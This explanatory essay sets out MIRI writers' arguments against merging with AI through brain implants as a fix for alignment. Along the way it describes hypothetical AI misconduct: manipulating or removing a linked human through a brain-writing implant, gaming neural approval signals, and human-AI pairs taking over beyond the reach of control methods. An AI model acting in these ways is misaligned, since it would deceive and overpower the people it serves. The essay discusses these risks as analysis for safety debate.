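# Why Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI writers say merging with AI through brain implants would not solve alignment

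## The proposal to merge with AI through brain implants

Elon Musk and several other technologists have proposed that people protect themselves from very capable artificial intelligence by joining their brains to it. They would do this through a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that connects the brain to a computer and reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or does both. The ambitious version of this idea is merging, in which a human brain and an AI would be joined so closely that they work as one mind. Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to build BCIs, and a few dozen people with serious neurological conditions now have its implants.

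The proposal responds to a worry about superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking. Alignment is the problem of making an AI pursue what its makers or humanity want, even when it is far more capable than they are. An unaligned superintelligence would pursue something else, and people would struggle to stop it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and writers at or close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are among the firmest critics of merging as an answer to that problem. Yudkowsky co-founded the institute in 2000, under another name, and has spent much of his career arguing that an unaligned superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Nate Soares, for years MIRI's executive director, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with him. Rob Bensinger has long worked on the institute's communications. TsviBT is the online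 name of Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher who now writes about human intelligence enhancement, the use of biological or technical means to make people smarter. They reply to Musk that connecting people to an AI would not change the AI's goals or let people keep pace with it, though they do want people to become smarter.

### Musk's argument

Musk has made his case piecemeal over several years. On 23 April 2017 he tweeted that the aspiration for Neuralink was "to avoid AI becoming other", as Shen reported in *Elon Musk Invented Neuralink Because He’s Worried About a Terminator-Style Attack* (2017). He seems to think that an AI that is part of you cannot also be your rival.

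Musk gave his reasons in a 2018 television interview, which Axios' *Elon Musk* summarises. He said digital intelligence would come to exceed biological intelligence "by a substantial margin". When *Homo sapiens* became much smarter than other primates, it pushed them into small corners of the world, and he thought people could end up in the same position. He concluded that humans had to merge with machines. Neuralink's long-term aim was a "symbiosis" with AI, which he thought was about a decade away. He also wanted a merger to spread intelligence widely, so that governments and large corporations would not have a monopoly on purely digital intelligence.

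Musk explains the mechanism at greatest length in a 2024 conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, published as Fridman's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. He argues that because a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody produces 86,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a day, a person's output averages less than one bit per second. (This treats a token as about one bit. A word usually carries several, so a talkative person might average somewhat more than one bit per second, but the order of magnitude is right.) Speech also loses information, since the speaker compresses a concept into a few syllables and hopes that the listener reconstructs something similar. Musk grants that this compression may be good for people because it forces them to pick out what matters, and he expects a faster channel to carry more padding, much as software became bloated once memory was cheap.

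Musk still wants to increase bandwidth, the rate at which information can pass between person and machine, because an AI might communicate at terabits (trillions of bits) per second. He says that for such a machine, a conversation with a human would be "like talking to a tree", and that even in the most benign scenario the AI would get bored waiting. He predicted that implants would reach a hundred bits per second, then a thousand, and five years on "maybe" a megabit (a million bits) per second.

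Fridman then asked what use a superintelligent species would have for humans. Musk answered that humans might serve as a "source of will". He pictures the mind in layers. The lowest is the limbic system, the brain's older emotional structures, which produce desires for food, sex and so on. Above it is the cortex, which thinks and plans. The cortex is much smarter, yet it spends most of its effort trying to keep the limbic system happy. Phones and laptops already form a "tertiary layer" that serves the same desires, which is why Musk says people are already cyborgs. AI would enlarge that layer, and if the pattern held, the AI too might simply be trying to make the human limbic system happy.

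An implant is supposed to change how this arrangement feels. Musk explained this to the blogger Tim Urban in 2017, in a passage quoted by the pseudonymous writer niplav in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*. A hungry person says "I'm hungry", not "my limbic system is hungry". In the same way, someone whose AI layer had solved a problem would feel that they had solved it themselves, and a disagreement with the AI would feel like an internal conflict.

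Higher bandwidth would explain how a person could keep up a conversation with a much faster machine, but not why the machine would care what the person says. For that, Musk relies on the brain's layers, arguing that the cortex serves the less intelligent limbic system, so an AI might serve people in the same way. But he describes the AI that works to please the limbic system, and the AI that merely gets bored, only "in a benign scenario". Taken at his word, Musk is describing what merging would be like if the AI were already fairly well disposed towards people, and the MIRI writers challenge this assumption.

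### Enhancement, merging and alignment aid

A BCI could affect the risk from AI in ways that have little to do with Musk's idea. In a 2021 post, the philosopher Robert Long sorted these ways into enhancement, merging and alignment aid. niplav reports this division and builds on it.

Enhancement means that the implant makes people better at thinking, and they then do something useful about AI, such as working out how to align it. This doesn't require connecting anyone's brain to an AI. Niplav's examples include looking up facts during a conversation, holding around eleven items in working memory instead of the normal seven, and sending a colleague a whole mental model without explaining it.

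In a merger, the AI is on the other end, and it becomes a working part of the person (or the person of it).

An implant used as an alignment aid would record brain activity to give researchers more information about what people value, and an AI could learn from that information. Niplav sketches something close to this, though under the heading of merging. An AI shows a person a range of possible outcomes, the person signals through the implant how desirable each one is, and the AI looks for ways to bring about the highest-rated ones.

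Musk's goal is to merge with AI. He calls this "symbiosis", wants AI not to become "other", and pictures it as a layer of the self. In the Fridman interview, he also suggests that implants could help with memory and says he wants to give paralysed patients a communication rate above the normal human one ("Let's give people superpowers"), but he treats such enhancement as a stage on the way to merging. He comes closest to describing an alignment aid when Fridman suggests that human motives could supply an AI's objective. Musk answers that he cares about understanding the universe and hopes that AI will too. Neither mentions using brain data to teach AI anything.

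The MIRI writers dismiss merging with AI but favour enhancement, and there is no contradiction in this because the two are separate proposals.

### What Neuralink's implants do in 2026

Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down in an accident in 2016, was the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. Vance's *The Merge* recounts that on 28 January 2024 a surgeon removed a circle of his skull and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the region that plans and carries out movement. The implant is about the size of a US quarter. According to Basenor's *Neuralink Shows Trial Participants Driving Wheelchairs With Their Minds*, it has over 1,000 electrodes on more than 100 threads. Musk told Fridman in 2024 that only 10 to 15 per cent of Arbaugh's electrodes were working, and that about 400 of the second patient's were giving signals.

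When a paralysed person tries to move a hand, neurons in the motor cortex still fire. The implant's electrodes record the firing, and a machine-learning model translates the pattern into cursor movements. The software only decodes intended movements, so Vance's claim that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain" is too strong. To consult a chatbot, Arbaugh moves a cursor to it, as anyone else would.

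Neuralink announced in January 2026 that it had 21 participants. Silverman reported in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the number had passed 30 by November. By then the US Food and Drug Administration had also allowed the company to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage study whose results can support an application to sell a device. The implant remains experimental and does not restore movement or sensation.

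Within those limits, participants operate computers and phones, and Arbaugh plays chess and video games. One man has fed himself with a robotic arm, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). In July 2026 Neuralink showed participants steering wheelchairs. In *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*, Myle describes a separate trial that turned a patient's imagined speech into audible words, in a reconstruction of the voice the patient had before falling ill.

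Cursor control is usually measured in bits per second, a score that combines how fast and how accurately a user selects targets on a screen. In 2017 researchers at Stanford University tested earlier, wired devices on three people, who scored 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7, as Popular Science noted in *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. People without disabilities score about 8 to 10 with an ordinary mouse. Tesla North reports that a Neuralink participant named Nick passed 10 in his first week. In October 2026 Neuralink announced a record of 11.32, as Antipov reported in *Рекорд мозга* (2026), after training a model on more than 50,000 hours of participants' brain recordings. The training also made the decoders more stable, so some users now recalibrate for ten minutes a week instead of ten minutes a day. Laboratories set different tasks and calculate scores differently,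 so comparisons between them are rough.

(Musk's own 2024 figure is a puzzle. In the transcript he credits Arbaugh with "a bit per second" and calls that twice the world record, and Popular Science could not tell which record he meant. "Eight bits per second", misheard, would make sense of it, since that is about double the Stanford result.)

Taken at face value, the best score has roughly tripled in nine years. Musk's megabit, which he thought might arrive around 2029, would require a score nearly ninety thousand times higher still. Musk's starting figure of "less than one" for human output is an average over a whole day, including sleep, while the record of 11.32 comes from a person doing a cursor task as well as they can. The two figures therefore don't show that an implant has multiplied human output elevenfold. The fair comparison is with a healthy person using a mouse, which the implant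 has slightly outperformed.

All of this involves sending information out of the brain. Merging would also require sending information in, which is much less advanced. Musk described a second product, Blindsight, that would give blind people sight by stimulating the visual cortex. Max Hodak, who co-founded Neuralink and now runs a rival, said in December 2025 that stimulating that region produces flashes of light but no structured vision. His company's device, a two-millimetre chip under the retina, has let people who had lost their central vision read again. It works partly because it feeds in the image before the eye compresses it for the optic nerve. Hodak said nobody knows how to feed in the compressed version.

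Neuralink has patented a more radical design than its present implant, an interface made of living neurons. The US patent was issued on 17 November 2026, as Inside BCI explained in *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026). Technicians would grow the cells outside the body and lay them on the surface of the cortex, where they would grow into the brain. A camera or electrodes would read them, and light would write to them. The design is attractive because every thread in the present implant displaces brain tissue, so adding more threads displaces more of it.

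### Others who argue for merging

Hodak, one of the inventors on that patent, founded Science Corporation in 2021 with Alan Mardinly, another of the inventors. His case for merging, in the interview transcribed as *Max Hodak (co-founder Neuralink)* (2025), starts from what neuroscientists call the binding problem and barely touches on bandwidth. Each half of the brain processes one half of the visual field, yet a person sees a single scene, and nobody knows how billions of separate neurons produce one experience. Hodak argues that if researchers worked that out, they could attach a "third hemisphere" to the brain's existing two and so change where a person begins and ends.

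He thinks it "very possible" that this gets figured out within a decade, but concedes that it depends on "some physics that we don't understand yet". He also finds it hard to imagine healthy thirty-year-olds having the surgery soon. He hopes BCIs will bring longer life and larger minds, and at least in that interview, he does not promote them as a way to make people safe from AI.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded Merge Labs, which has raised $252 million for non-invasive brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) and is still at an early research stage, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture*. OpenAI wrote in *Investing in Merge Labs* that it invested because BCIs will give people a natural way to interact with AI. That reason concerns convenience and usefulness more than survival.

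The newest advocate, vie McCoy, does base the case for merging on the danger from AI. On 4 December 2026 McCoy announced on X that they had resigned as a researcher at OpenAI to pursue "Coevolution" full-time, because they suspected humanity was on track for permanent disempowerment. McCoy does not expect extinction by default. In a post that Huffman reproduced in *Coevolution* (2026), McCoy predicts that people will end up "ruled over by machines (of loving grace)", a future similar to the one in Musk's primate comparison but with kinder rulers. McCoy suggests thinking in terms of "p(zoo)", a play on p(doom), the field's slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity.

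Unlike Musk, McCoy wants people to become smarter before machines do. McCoy proposes that developers slow the most advanced models and that people make themselves smarter "using neurotech first", so that they can make a better-informed decision about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. McCoy does not say in the post what the neurotech would be. Huffman guesses at implants, and adds that he might like a maths coprocessor in his head but would refuse an internet connection. Although McCoy's statement that "we must grow together" sounds like merging, the plan is closer to what the MIRI writers want than to anything Musk has proposed.

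## Why a link to a brain would neither align an AI nor let people keep up

The MIRI writers object to merging for two independent reasons. It would not change the AI's goals, and people would still be too slow. Even a perfect implant with unlimited bandwidth would not answer the first objection.

### An unaligned AI inside the body

In 2022 a bingo card of "bad AI alignment takes" circulated on Twitter, with "Just merge with the AIs" as one of its squares. Rob Bensinger objected that such cards mock arguments without explaining what is wrong with them, so he wrote a short answer to each square. His answer to this one began "An unaligned AI is an unaligned AI", and he added that it makes no difference whether the AI is inside your body or outside it. Putting an AI inside your body doesn't give it your values, just as a cancer is no less harmful for being inside you. He allowed that merging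 "might be a fine idea", but said it could not replace a solution to alignment.

Bensinger had warned that his answers were only conversation-starters, and one commenter thought this was the weak one on the list. The commenter thought Bensinger had treated merging as putting a machine physically inside a person. People who propose merging mean joining minds, through a link fast enough that the resulting AI system contains a human mind. That is a fair complaint about the cancer comparison, because Musk's hopes depend on an exchange of thoughts, which a tumour doesn't have with its host.

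The same commenter then gave a better argument for Bensinger's conclusion, one that applies even if the minds really do join. Not every part of the human brain carries human values, and a person can have no moral sense at all. So a system that includes a human mind need not act on that human's values, however decent the human was beforehand. It would be a strange new entity, and somebody would have to study it and perhaps align it, like any other AI prototype.

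Anyone who favours merging therefore has to explain how the human's values come to govern the rest of the system. A fast link can give the AI information about what a person wants, but the AI could use that information against the person, as a swindler does.

One kind of merger might work. A comment under niplav's post quotes a 2015 survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, who thought a person might keep their original values if the extension used the same basic architecture as the brain and integrated with it gradually. But they thought connecting a brain to programs very unlike it could change how the brain itself worked and produce "cyborg values" that ordinary people don't share. This is an example of value drift, in which changing how a mind works changes what it cares about. Nobody designed today's AI systems as extensions of a cortex, so merging with one looks much more like the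 second case.

Musk answers this, in a way, by describing the mind as layers, with AI as one more layer of the self. In the version he gave Tim Urban, an AI's ideas would feel like your own, just as hunger does. Niplav calls this comparison leaky, because the limbic system isn't "a more intelligent optimizer than the cortex with different goals". (An optimizer is a system that searches for ways to reach some goal.) An unaligned superintelligence could form a plan that your cortex is unable to follow, which hunger can't do.

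That reply does not answer the other version of Musk's argument, which he gave Lex Fridman. In that version, the AI would serve its user as the cortex serves the limbic system, with a smarter layer working to satisfy a simpler one. But the cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one body, where neither could leave descendants without the other. Nothing similar ties an AI's goals to its user's. Even in people, the cortex does not always satisfy the limbic system. Someone who wants to lose weight can take a drug that suppresses appetite, in which case the cortex has reduced the hunger instead of satisfying it. An AI layered above the cortex could likewise suppress its user's wishes instead of fulfilling them, if the implant could write to the brain.

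*Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) describes a mild form of this. An AI model connected to someone's brain and given the job of maximising speed or engagement might learn to nudge the person's moods and choices to increase it. Much of what the brain does lies below awareness, so the person might not notice, or might invent reasons for choices the system had steered (psychologists call this choice blindness). A device that both reads and stimulates the brain could also rewire the brain's circuits over time. When Urban finally understood Musk's idea, he wrote, "The AI would be me. Fully." If a merger does feel like that, the user loses the usual sign that the persuasion is coming from someone else.

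Niplav also argues that a capable, unaligned AI with almost any goal would have a reason to remove the human attached to it if that human could interfere with its plans. A link that can write to neurons would make removing the human easier. People have long had to cope with manipulation through talk, but as far as niplav knows, the brain has no defences against an opponent that works on it directly. A read-only link would avoid this danger, though the AI would still learn human psychology faster. Niplav explicitly assumes an AI that pursues its goal as fully as it can, and an AI with weaker or more muddled goals might leave the human alone.

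If the AI is already aligned, people don't need the merger for safety. Carl Shulman, a researcher then associated with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made this point in a comment that another reader quoted to niplav. He thought making an aligned AI through a BCI "basically requires having aligned AGI to link with". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most kinds of thinking about as well as people. Anyone who still wanted a merger could get it from the aligned AI later.

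### Whether brain data could teach an AI human values

Shulman's point doesn't cover an AI that is still in training, whose goals its makers can still change. Robert Long's "alignment aid" would be used at this stage, with brain recordings as evidence of what people value. Bensinger's reply doesn't apply to this proposal, because none of its proponents claim that an AI picks up values by being near a brain.

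Some people currently support using brain data to help align AI. A standard way to adjust a model is to train it to produce answers that people rate highly. According to *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these ratings reflect only part of how people value things, and this may be one reason models remain imperfectly aligned. The paper proposes training models directly on human brain data. A podcast episode with the neurotechnologist Thorsten Zander, *Teaching AI empathy using brain signals*, comes with a bolder claim, that AIs with access to people's brain signals could get "much better at understanding what we truly value". Zander works on passive brain-computer interfaces, which pick up a person's mental state from outside the skull.

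In the forum post *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?*, someone asked whether implants could help AI models that struggle to understand human values. Niplav replied that alignment is about "making cognition aimable at all", meaning getting a system to pursue any goal its makers choose, and that understanding wasn't the difficulty. Bensinger says much the same elsewhere in his bingo answers. A smarter AI could model human values better but still wouldn't pursue them unless somebody had trained it to.

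That is a good reply to the podcast's claim, but it is weaker against the proposal to train on brain data, because training changes what a model does as well as what it knows. Suppose people rate flattery highly, but flattery and real help look different in brain recordings. Training on the recordings would then give a model a better target. Its makers would still not know whether it would keep pursuing that target once it was far more capable than they were, which is niplav's concern.

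The better target also gives an AI a new way to cheat, because it can raise a neural signal of approval either by finding outcomes that people value or by showing them something that sets off the signal. Another of Bensinger's commenters sketched a system of this kind, in which the AI simulates the results of possible actions and a person's judgement filters them, and then wondered whether "it could show you something to fool you". Niplav also doubts that the brain keeps a person's ultimate goals separate from the habits and plans that serve them. If it doesn't, there is no obvious place to record those goals from. Brain data might still improve training somewhat, which would be useful but is much less than Musk claims.

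### The horse and the Model T

The argument about pace goes back at least to Horgan's 2016 interview with Yudkowsky, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. Horgan asked how Yudkowsky's expectations differed from those of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor best known for predicting that humans and machines will merge. Yudkowsky said he didn't think merging was a likely source of the first superhuman intelligences. He compared it to fitting a horse with a powered exoskeleton, which engineers couldn't start doing until a hundred years after the first cars, and said "a real car would still be faster than that".

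Later in the interview, Horgan asked whether he had a shot at becoming a superintelligent cyborg. Yudkowsky asked why the question specified a cyborg. He said "I don't want to be a cyborg" and argued that each added detail makes a forecast less probable, even if it makes the story more vivid.

In 2016 Yudkowsky was only predicting which would come first, but by 2025 he was making a stronger claim. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares begin their answer to the question *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* with "No." They write that enhanced humans could not compete with a superintelligence, just as cyborg horses built with 1908 technology could not have competed with the Model T, which Ford launched that year. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car is possible in principle, but nobody would have built one before the racing car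 or at around the same time, even with a head start of two to twenty years on the first mass-market car.

The comparison holds only if brains, like horses, are hard to modify and full of parts that nobody designed, while engineers can redesign the machine as they please. The comparison doesn't prove this by itself, and Yudkowsky and Soares support it with several points about what an implant would have to do.

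Yudkowsky and Soares start with getting information into the brain. Screens already bring the internet into people's heads, and the visual cortex is very good at taking in words. To beat reading, an implant would have to fit new knowledge into the beliefs and skills a person already has, not just deposit data in the brain. As far as they know, scientists are a long way from decoding the "data format" in which the brain holds thoughts and experiences. Implants that stimulate the visual cortex can't yet deliver even a structured picture, which is presumably simpler to deliver than a working knowledge of chemistry.

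They also worry, in a footnote, that if scientists began to work out the format, AI researchers might use the partial results before the biologists finished. There is some support for this in the interview *Max Hodak (co-founder Neuralink)*, where Hodak describes AI and brain research as converging.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that keyboards, mice and steering wheels are hard to beat for getting information out of a brain. This point has held up worst, because the best Neuralink users already move a cursor slightly faster than people do with a mouse. *意念直接连接AI系统，会不会引发新的社会伦理问题？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a self-published Chinese article, reports that patients in one speech-restoration project reached 75 words a minute in the first week after surgery, with about 6 per cent of the words wrong. Most people type more slowly than that, though they talk about twice as fast.

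Others expect to link brains to AI without surgery. Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, describes moving to Conduit, a company that trains models to turn brain signals recorded outside the skull into text. She predicts that "in a couple years" people will talk to their AIs mainly by thinking, though her job depends on that forecast. *Most Frontier Employee Work in 2028 Will Be Done Through Brain-Computer Interfaces* (programjames, 2026) supports its forecast by pointing to new magnetic sensors that work at room temperature and are nearly as sensitive as the superconducting equipment mind reading has so far required, though they are still very expensive.

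Bashkansky imagines a working morning in 2027 when brain implants work as their supporters hope. She sits down to look at the results from an AI agent that has been busy for more than a day. She glances at a plot, a few paragraphs and some notation for about ten seconds each. The device turns her reactions into requests, and the software hands each request to another agent. She no longer has to type, but the work still has to wait for her to look at it, which she does at human speed.

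Niplav argues that most proposals for merging amount to faster interaction between a person and a computer. If an implant makes people twice as good at supervising an AI, that advantage disappears once the AI becomes twice as capable. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI can have whatever the human has. A person might one day download experiences from the internet and control ten computers by thought, but an AI could do the same ten thousand times faster with a million computers.

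### Why the human part would set the pace

The comparison to a cyborg horse racing a car doesn't quite fit Musk's proposal, which is closer to hitching the horse to the car. The merged system would contain the AI, so it isn't obvious why it would be slower than the AI alone.

Whether a brain link would let people keep up with an AI depends on how much of the work has to pass through the brain. Yudkowsky told Horgan that human nerve fibres carry signals at around a millionth of the speed of light, and an implant that reads those signals sooner doesn't make the neurons faster.

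Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A job takes an unaided person 100 hours. A tenth of it has to run at human speed, and the AI does the rest 1,000 times faster. The human part still takes 10 hours, and the other 90 hours shrink to about five and a half minutes. The speed-up for the whole job is

1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 9.9

so the pair is only about 9.9 times faster than the person was. An infinitely fast AI would raise that to 10. (Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law.) If an implant doubled the speed of the human part as well, the pair would be nearly 20 times faster. An AI that could do the whole job at its own speed would finish in six minutes. For the pair to manage even half that speed, the human share would have to fall from a tenth of the job to about a thousandth.

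With a share that small, the person is hardly part of the system. In their survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy credit the AI researcher Hugo de Garis with a similar argument from 2005, that the electronic part of a hybrid would so outweigh the biological part that the whole would barely differ from a pure AI. They report that even Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that direct links between brains and computers would keep people level with AI for only another couple of decades.

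*How humans will achieve immortality by transcending biology* argues that implants could improve fast enough for people to keep up with AI. If everyone at Neuralink had an implant that made them better at designing implants, they would design a better one, which would make them better designers again. This is possible in principle, but each round needs surgery and then trials in people. Neuralink took from 2016 to 2024 to reach its first patient, with a device that doesn't make anyone smarter. AI developers can run the same kind of loop in software.

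### Human-AI pairs might still get there first

The arithmetic above assumes that the AI could do the person's tenth of the job by itself. If it can't, only the pair can finish, however slowly. This is the best reply to the argument about pace. In *Cyborg Takeover*, Soundar and alkjash (2026) make a version of it that they label "paranoid speculation". By a cyborg they mean a human and an AI whose thinking is closely integrated, with or without an implant. They expect such pairs to reach dangerous levels of capability before any AI does alone.

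Their example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of its generalised form that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Soundar and alkjash had expected OpenAI to get there first. Mathematicians generally rated ChatGPT above Claude for research, and in one public tally ChatGPT had about four times as many results. OpenAI also had a professional maths team and the best earlier result towards the hypothesis, while Anthropic's effort seems to have been Alpöge working in his spare time. Having the right person seems to have made up for the weaker model.

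That is one case, and Claude may have been better at this problem than its reputation suggested. Alpöge's own account, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month, also supports the opposite conclusion, because he says he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

Chess went through something similar on a longer timescale. *Cyborg Periods* divides the history of a skill into a human period, a cyborg period in which teams of humans and AIs beat either alone, and an AI period in which the human contribution is "negligible to negative". Chess and go have reached the AI period. Some skills may never reach it, and others may pass through the cyborg period very quickly.

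Yudkowsky's 2016 forecast about what comes first is less secure than it looked, at least if a mathematician with a chatbot counts as a merger. People working with AI may stay ahead of AI alone in some fields for a while. That does little for Musk's case, because the example involves no implant and a lead of a few years would not protect anyone from the superintelligence that came afterwards. Soundar and alkjash don't offer their cyborgs as protection either. They worry that a human and an AI working together could take over, and they argue that alignment and control methods meant for AI alone won't be enough to prevent it. An AI that did exactly what its human partner wanted could still be a disaster for everyone else.

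They also warn that the pairs could keep getting more capable during a pause in AI research, as more people adopted the existing models and the interfaces improved. This would complicate the MIRI writers' proposal to halt AI development so that smarter people have time to solve alignment.

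## Why MIRI writers favour making people smarter instead

Yudkowsky and other MIRI writers want nobody to build a superintelligence until researchers know how to align it. They doubt that today's researchers can work that out, so they want smarter people to do it. Musk instead wants people to keep up with a superintelligence after somebody has built it. Enhanced researchers would still think far more slowly than a superintelligence, but under the MIRI writers' plan this doesn't matter, because there would be no superintelligence to compete with during the research.

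Designing an aligned AI is easy to confuse with controlling one. In a forum discussion titled *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, one commenter asked how a person with an IQ of 200 was supposed to control an AI with an IQ of 2,000. Another answered that the person would instead design an AI that shared people's goals, so nobody would need to control it.

### How the position developed

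In March 2023 Yudkowsky published an article in *Time* calling for a moratorium on large AI training runs. The next day the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him what people should do with the time a moratorium would give them. Yudkowsky didn't expect anyone to solve alignment within a few years. He said a sane planet would "shut it all down and work on human intelligence enhancement". If he could dictate the law, he would exempt from the shutdown AI that dealt only with biology and had learned nothing from internet text.

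He wasn't hopeful about enhancement. He doubted there would be time for genetically engineered people to grow up, and he called enhancement one of several "Hail Mary" passes. Another was to put people in brain scanners and train them to notice when they were rationalising. He also mentioned brain emulation, or uploading: running a detailed computer simulation of a scanned human brain. He thought that was dangerous too, though less lethal than AI.

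Yudkowsky put the argument most briefly in a forum comment, where he said his message to humanity was "back off and augment", as opposed to "back off and solve it with a clever theory". Someone asked how the enhanced people would solve the problem. He replied that they could do it however they liked, "once they're past the point of expecting things to work that sometimes don't work". He had his own guesses, but thought any group that still needed his hints should wait and enhance itself further. One reader objected that this would harm the research field Yudkowsky had helped to found, arguing that no science has ever required newcomers to work out the foundations for themselves.

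In 2024 MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares thought humanity should not attempt alignment at its current level of ability. Soares proposed pursuing brain emulation or enhancement first, then having the resulting smarter people work on alignment. Part of the appeal was that regulators would struggle to tell when it had become safe to resume AI development, whereas enhancement carries lower risks and has clearer signs of success. Bourgon noted that people at MIRI differed in how hopeful they were about this approach.

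MIRI did not campaign for human enhancement, however. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) aimed to persuade major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and did not include enhancement. It said in a footnote that it would be tragic if people never built smarter-than-human AI, so the shutdown is meant to end one day.

Yudkowsky discussed enhancement on Daniel Faggella's podcast *The Trajectory* in January 2025, in an episode titled *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*. Later that year, he and Soares gave the fullest statement of the idea in the online supplement to Chapter 13 of their book, under the question *Why would making humans smarter help?* They describe enhancement as the most promising of many things humanity might try after a shutdown, but say it is very uncertain whether it would work. They add that readers who dislike the idea can still help stop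 AI and argue about enhancement afterwards.

Yudkowsky said much the same in January 2026 at an event held by Humanity+, a transhumanist organisation, according to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026). He had become more pessimistic about building AI safely by any method after watching how people had handled it, but he still had "some hope" for human enhancement. Natasha Vita-More, on the same panel, preferred merging with AI.

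### Knowing a real solution from a false one

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think alignment is impossible. They think that when researchers today believe they have solved it, their belief is poor evidence that they have.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment researchers with alchemists. Physicists can turn lead into gold by knocking particles out of lead atoms. Knowing how to do that should feel different from having a beautiful but worthless theory of transmutation, but the alchemists couldn't tell that they had only a worthless theory. Scientists can usually recover from this kind of mistake, because the experiment fails and they try something else. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the first failure with a superintelligence to kill everyone.

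One person who posted about the Faggella interview had studied cognitive biases as a neuroscientist and had believed that aligning an AI agent built on a language model was easy enough for a human organisation to do. After spending more time on Yudkowsky's argument, they began to suspect that this belief was a product of bias, and they ended up "thoroughly uncertain".

Many researchers would like to give the alignment problem to an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve what the best human researchers can't would already be smart enough to be dangerous. Its makers would also have no known answers to train it on and no reliable way to check its work. When Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a computer could check every step. Nobody has a comparable check for the claim that an AI will still be aligned once it is far more capable than its makers. The objection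 is weaker against using AI for the routine parts of alignment research, although people would still have to judge the results, which Yudkowsky and Soares think they do badly.

The remaining option is to make the judges better. Yudkowsky and Soares picture people one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. Einstein worked out general relativity from slight evidence, decades before anyone could compare clocks on satellites with clocks on the ground. Enhanced researchers might do this more reliably, and might notice when they were rationalising. They would still make plenty of mistakes, but when they expected an idea to work, it would.

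This may not take a higher IQ. One commenter in the forum discussion suggested that if the trouble is overconfidence, an organisation could adopt a rule of being extremely certain before it acts. Another thought alignment was about as hard as other technical fields and had made little progress because it was young and poorly funded. The usual reply is that anyone can see whether a new model is more capable, but it is often unclear whether an alignment idea is progress. That explains why money alone might not help, but it doesn't show that the field needs smarter researchers, since a good test for alignment ideas would help researchers of any ability.

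### Why the halt has to come first

Yudkowsky and Soares write that making people smarter, even smarter than Einstein, won't save anyone if the next basic breakthrough in AI comes in 2028 or 2032. They doubt that enhanced researchers could solve alignment in the middle of an arms race, even if someone used today's AI to develop the medical technology for enhancing them. They have in mind many such researchers working for years or decades.

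In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), TsviBT gives a reason why making people smarter wouldn't get alignment solved before unaligned AGI arrives. (HIA is his abbreviation for human intelligence amplification, and X-risk means existential risk.) Suppose, with invented numbers, that unaligned AGI is ten years away and a solution to alignment is forty. If enhanced people double the speed of both kinds of research, AGI arrives in five years and the solution in twenty, so AGI still comes first. To change the order, somebody has to hold back AI development while alignment research continues.

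In this view, a pause also depends on enhancement. *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, a 2026 FAQ that shares TsviBT's position, compares a pause without a longer-term plan to bailing out a leaking boat without ever mending the hull. It argues that if enhancement is the only way out, getting it a year earlier is worth as much as making the pause last a year longer.

### Trusting smarter people but not smarter machines

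No one can read a human brain well enough to verify what its owner wants. If being unable to verify an AI's goals is a reason to distrust it, the same seems to apply to enhanced people. One forum critic said anyone frightened of machines smarter than people should be just as uneasy about people with IQs above 300 who still had ordinary animal instincts and a drive for status. Patel thought AI models might also begin with something like human psychology, because they learn from human writing.

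Yudkowsky told Patel that an actor who plays a character doesn't become that character. A language model learns to predict everyone on the internet, switching from one person to the next, and Yudkowsky thought whatever does the predicting was unlikely to resemble any of them. He compared this to his own childhood, when his parents tried to raise him as an Orthodox Jew and he learned to give the right answers without believing them. Patel pointed out that most children brought up in a religion keep it. Yudkowsky agreed, but said this was because the religions that survive are the ones that suit human beings, and that far more children would abandon a religion introduced by aliens.

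He favours enhancing people because he thinks many of them already care about others, and enhancement would leave most of the machinery behind that caring unchanged. His argument doesn't assume that intelligence makes people good. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI on roughly that assumption, to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, and gave it up within a few years. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page that recruits biotechnologists and funders through the book's website, claims only that some very smart people are very altruistic and that others have a chance of identifying them.

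At the Humanity+ event he said that "A lot of humans start out friendly" and that you can tell whether you have made them smarter, whereas getting a small AI to say the right things today doesn't tell you whose side it will be on later. This argument fits an adult whose character people already know better than it fits germline engineering, which means choosing or changing the genome of a sperm, egg or embryo so that the resulting child carries it in every cell. There is no earlier version of that child to compare, so people would have to judge the enhanced adult as they judge anyone else, and a very clever person could presumably fool them.

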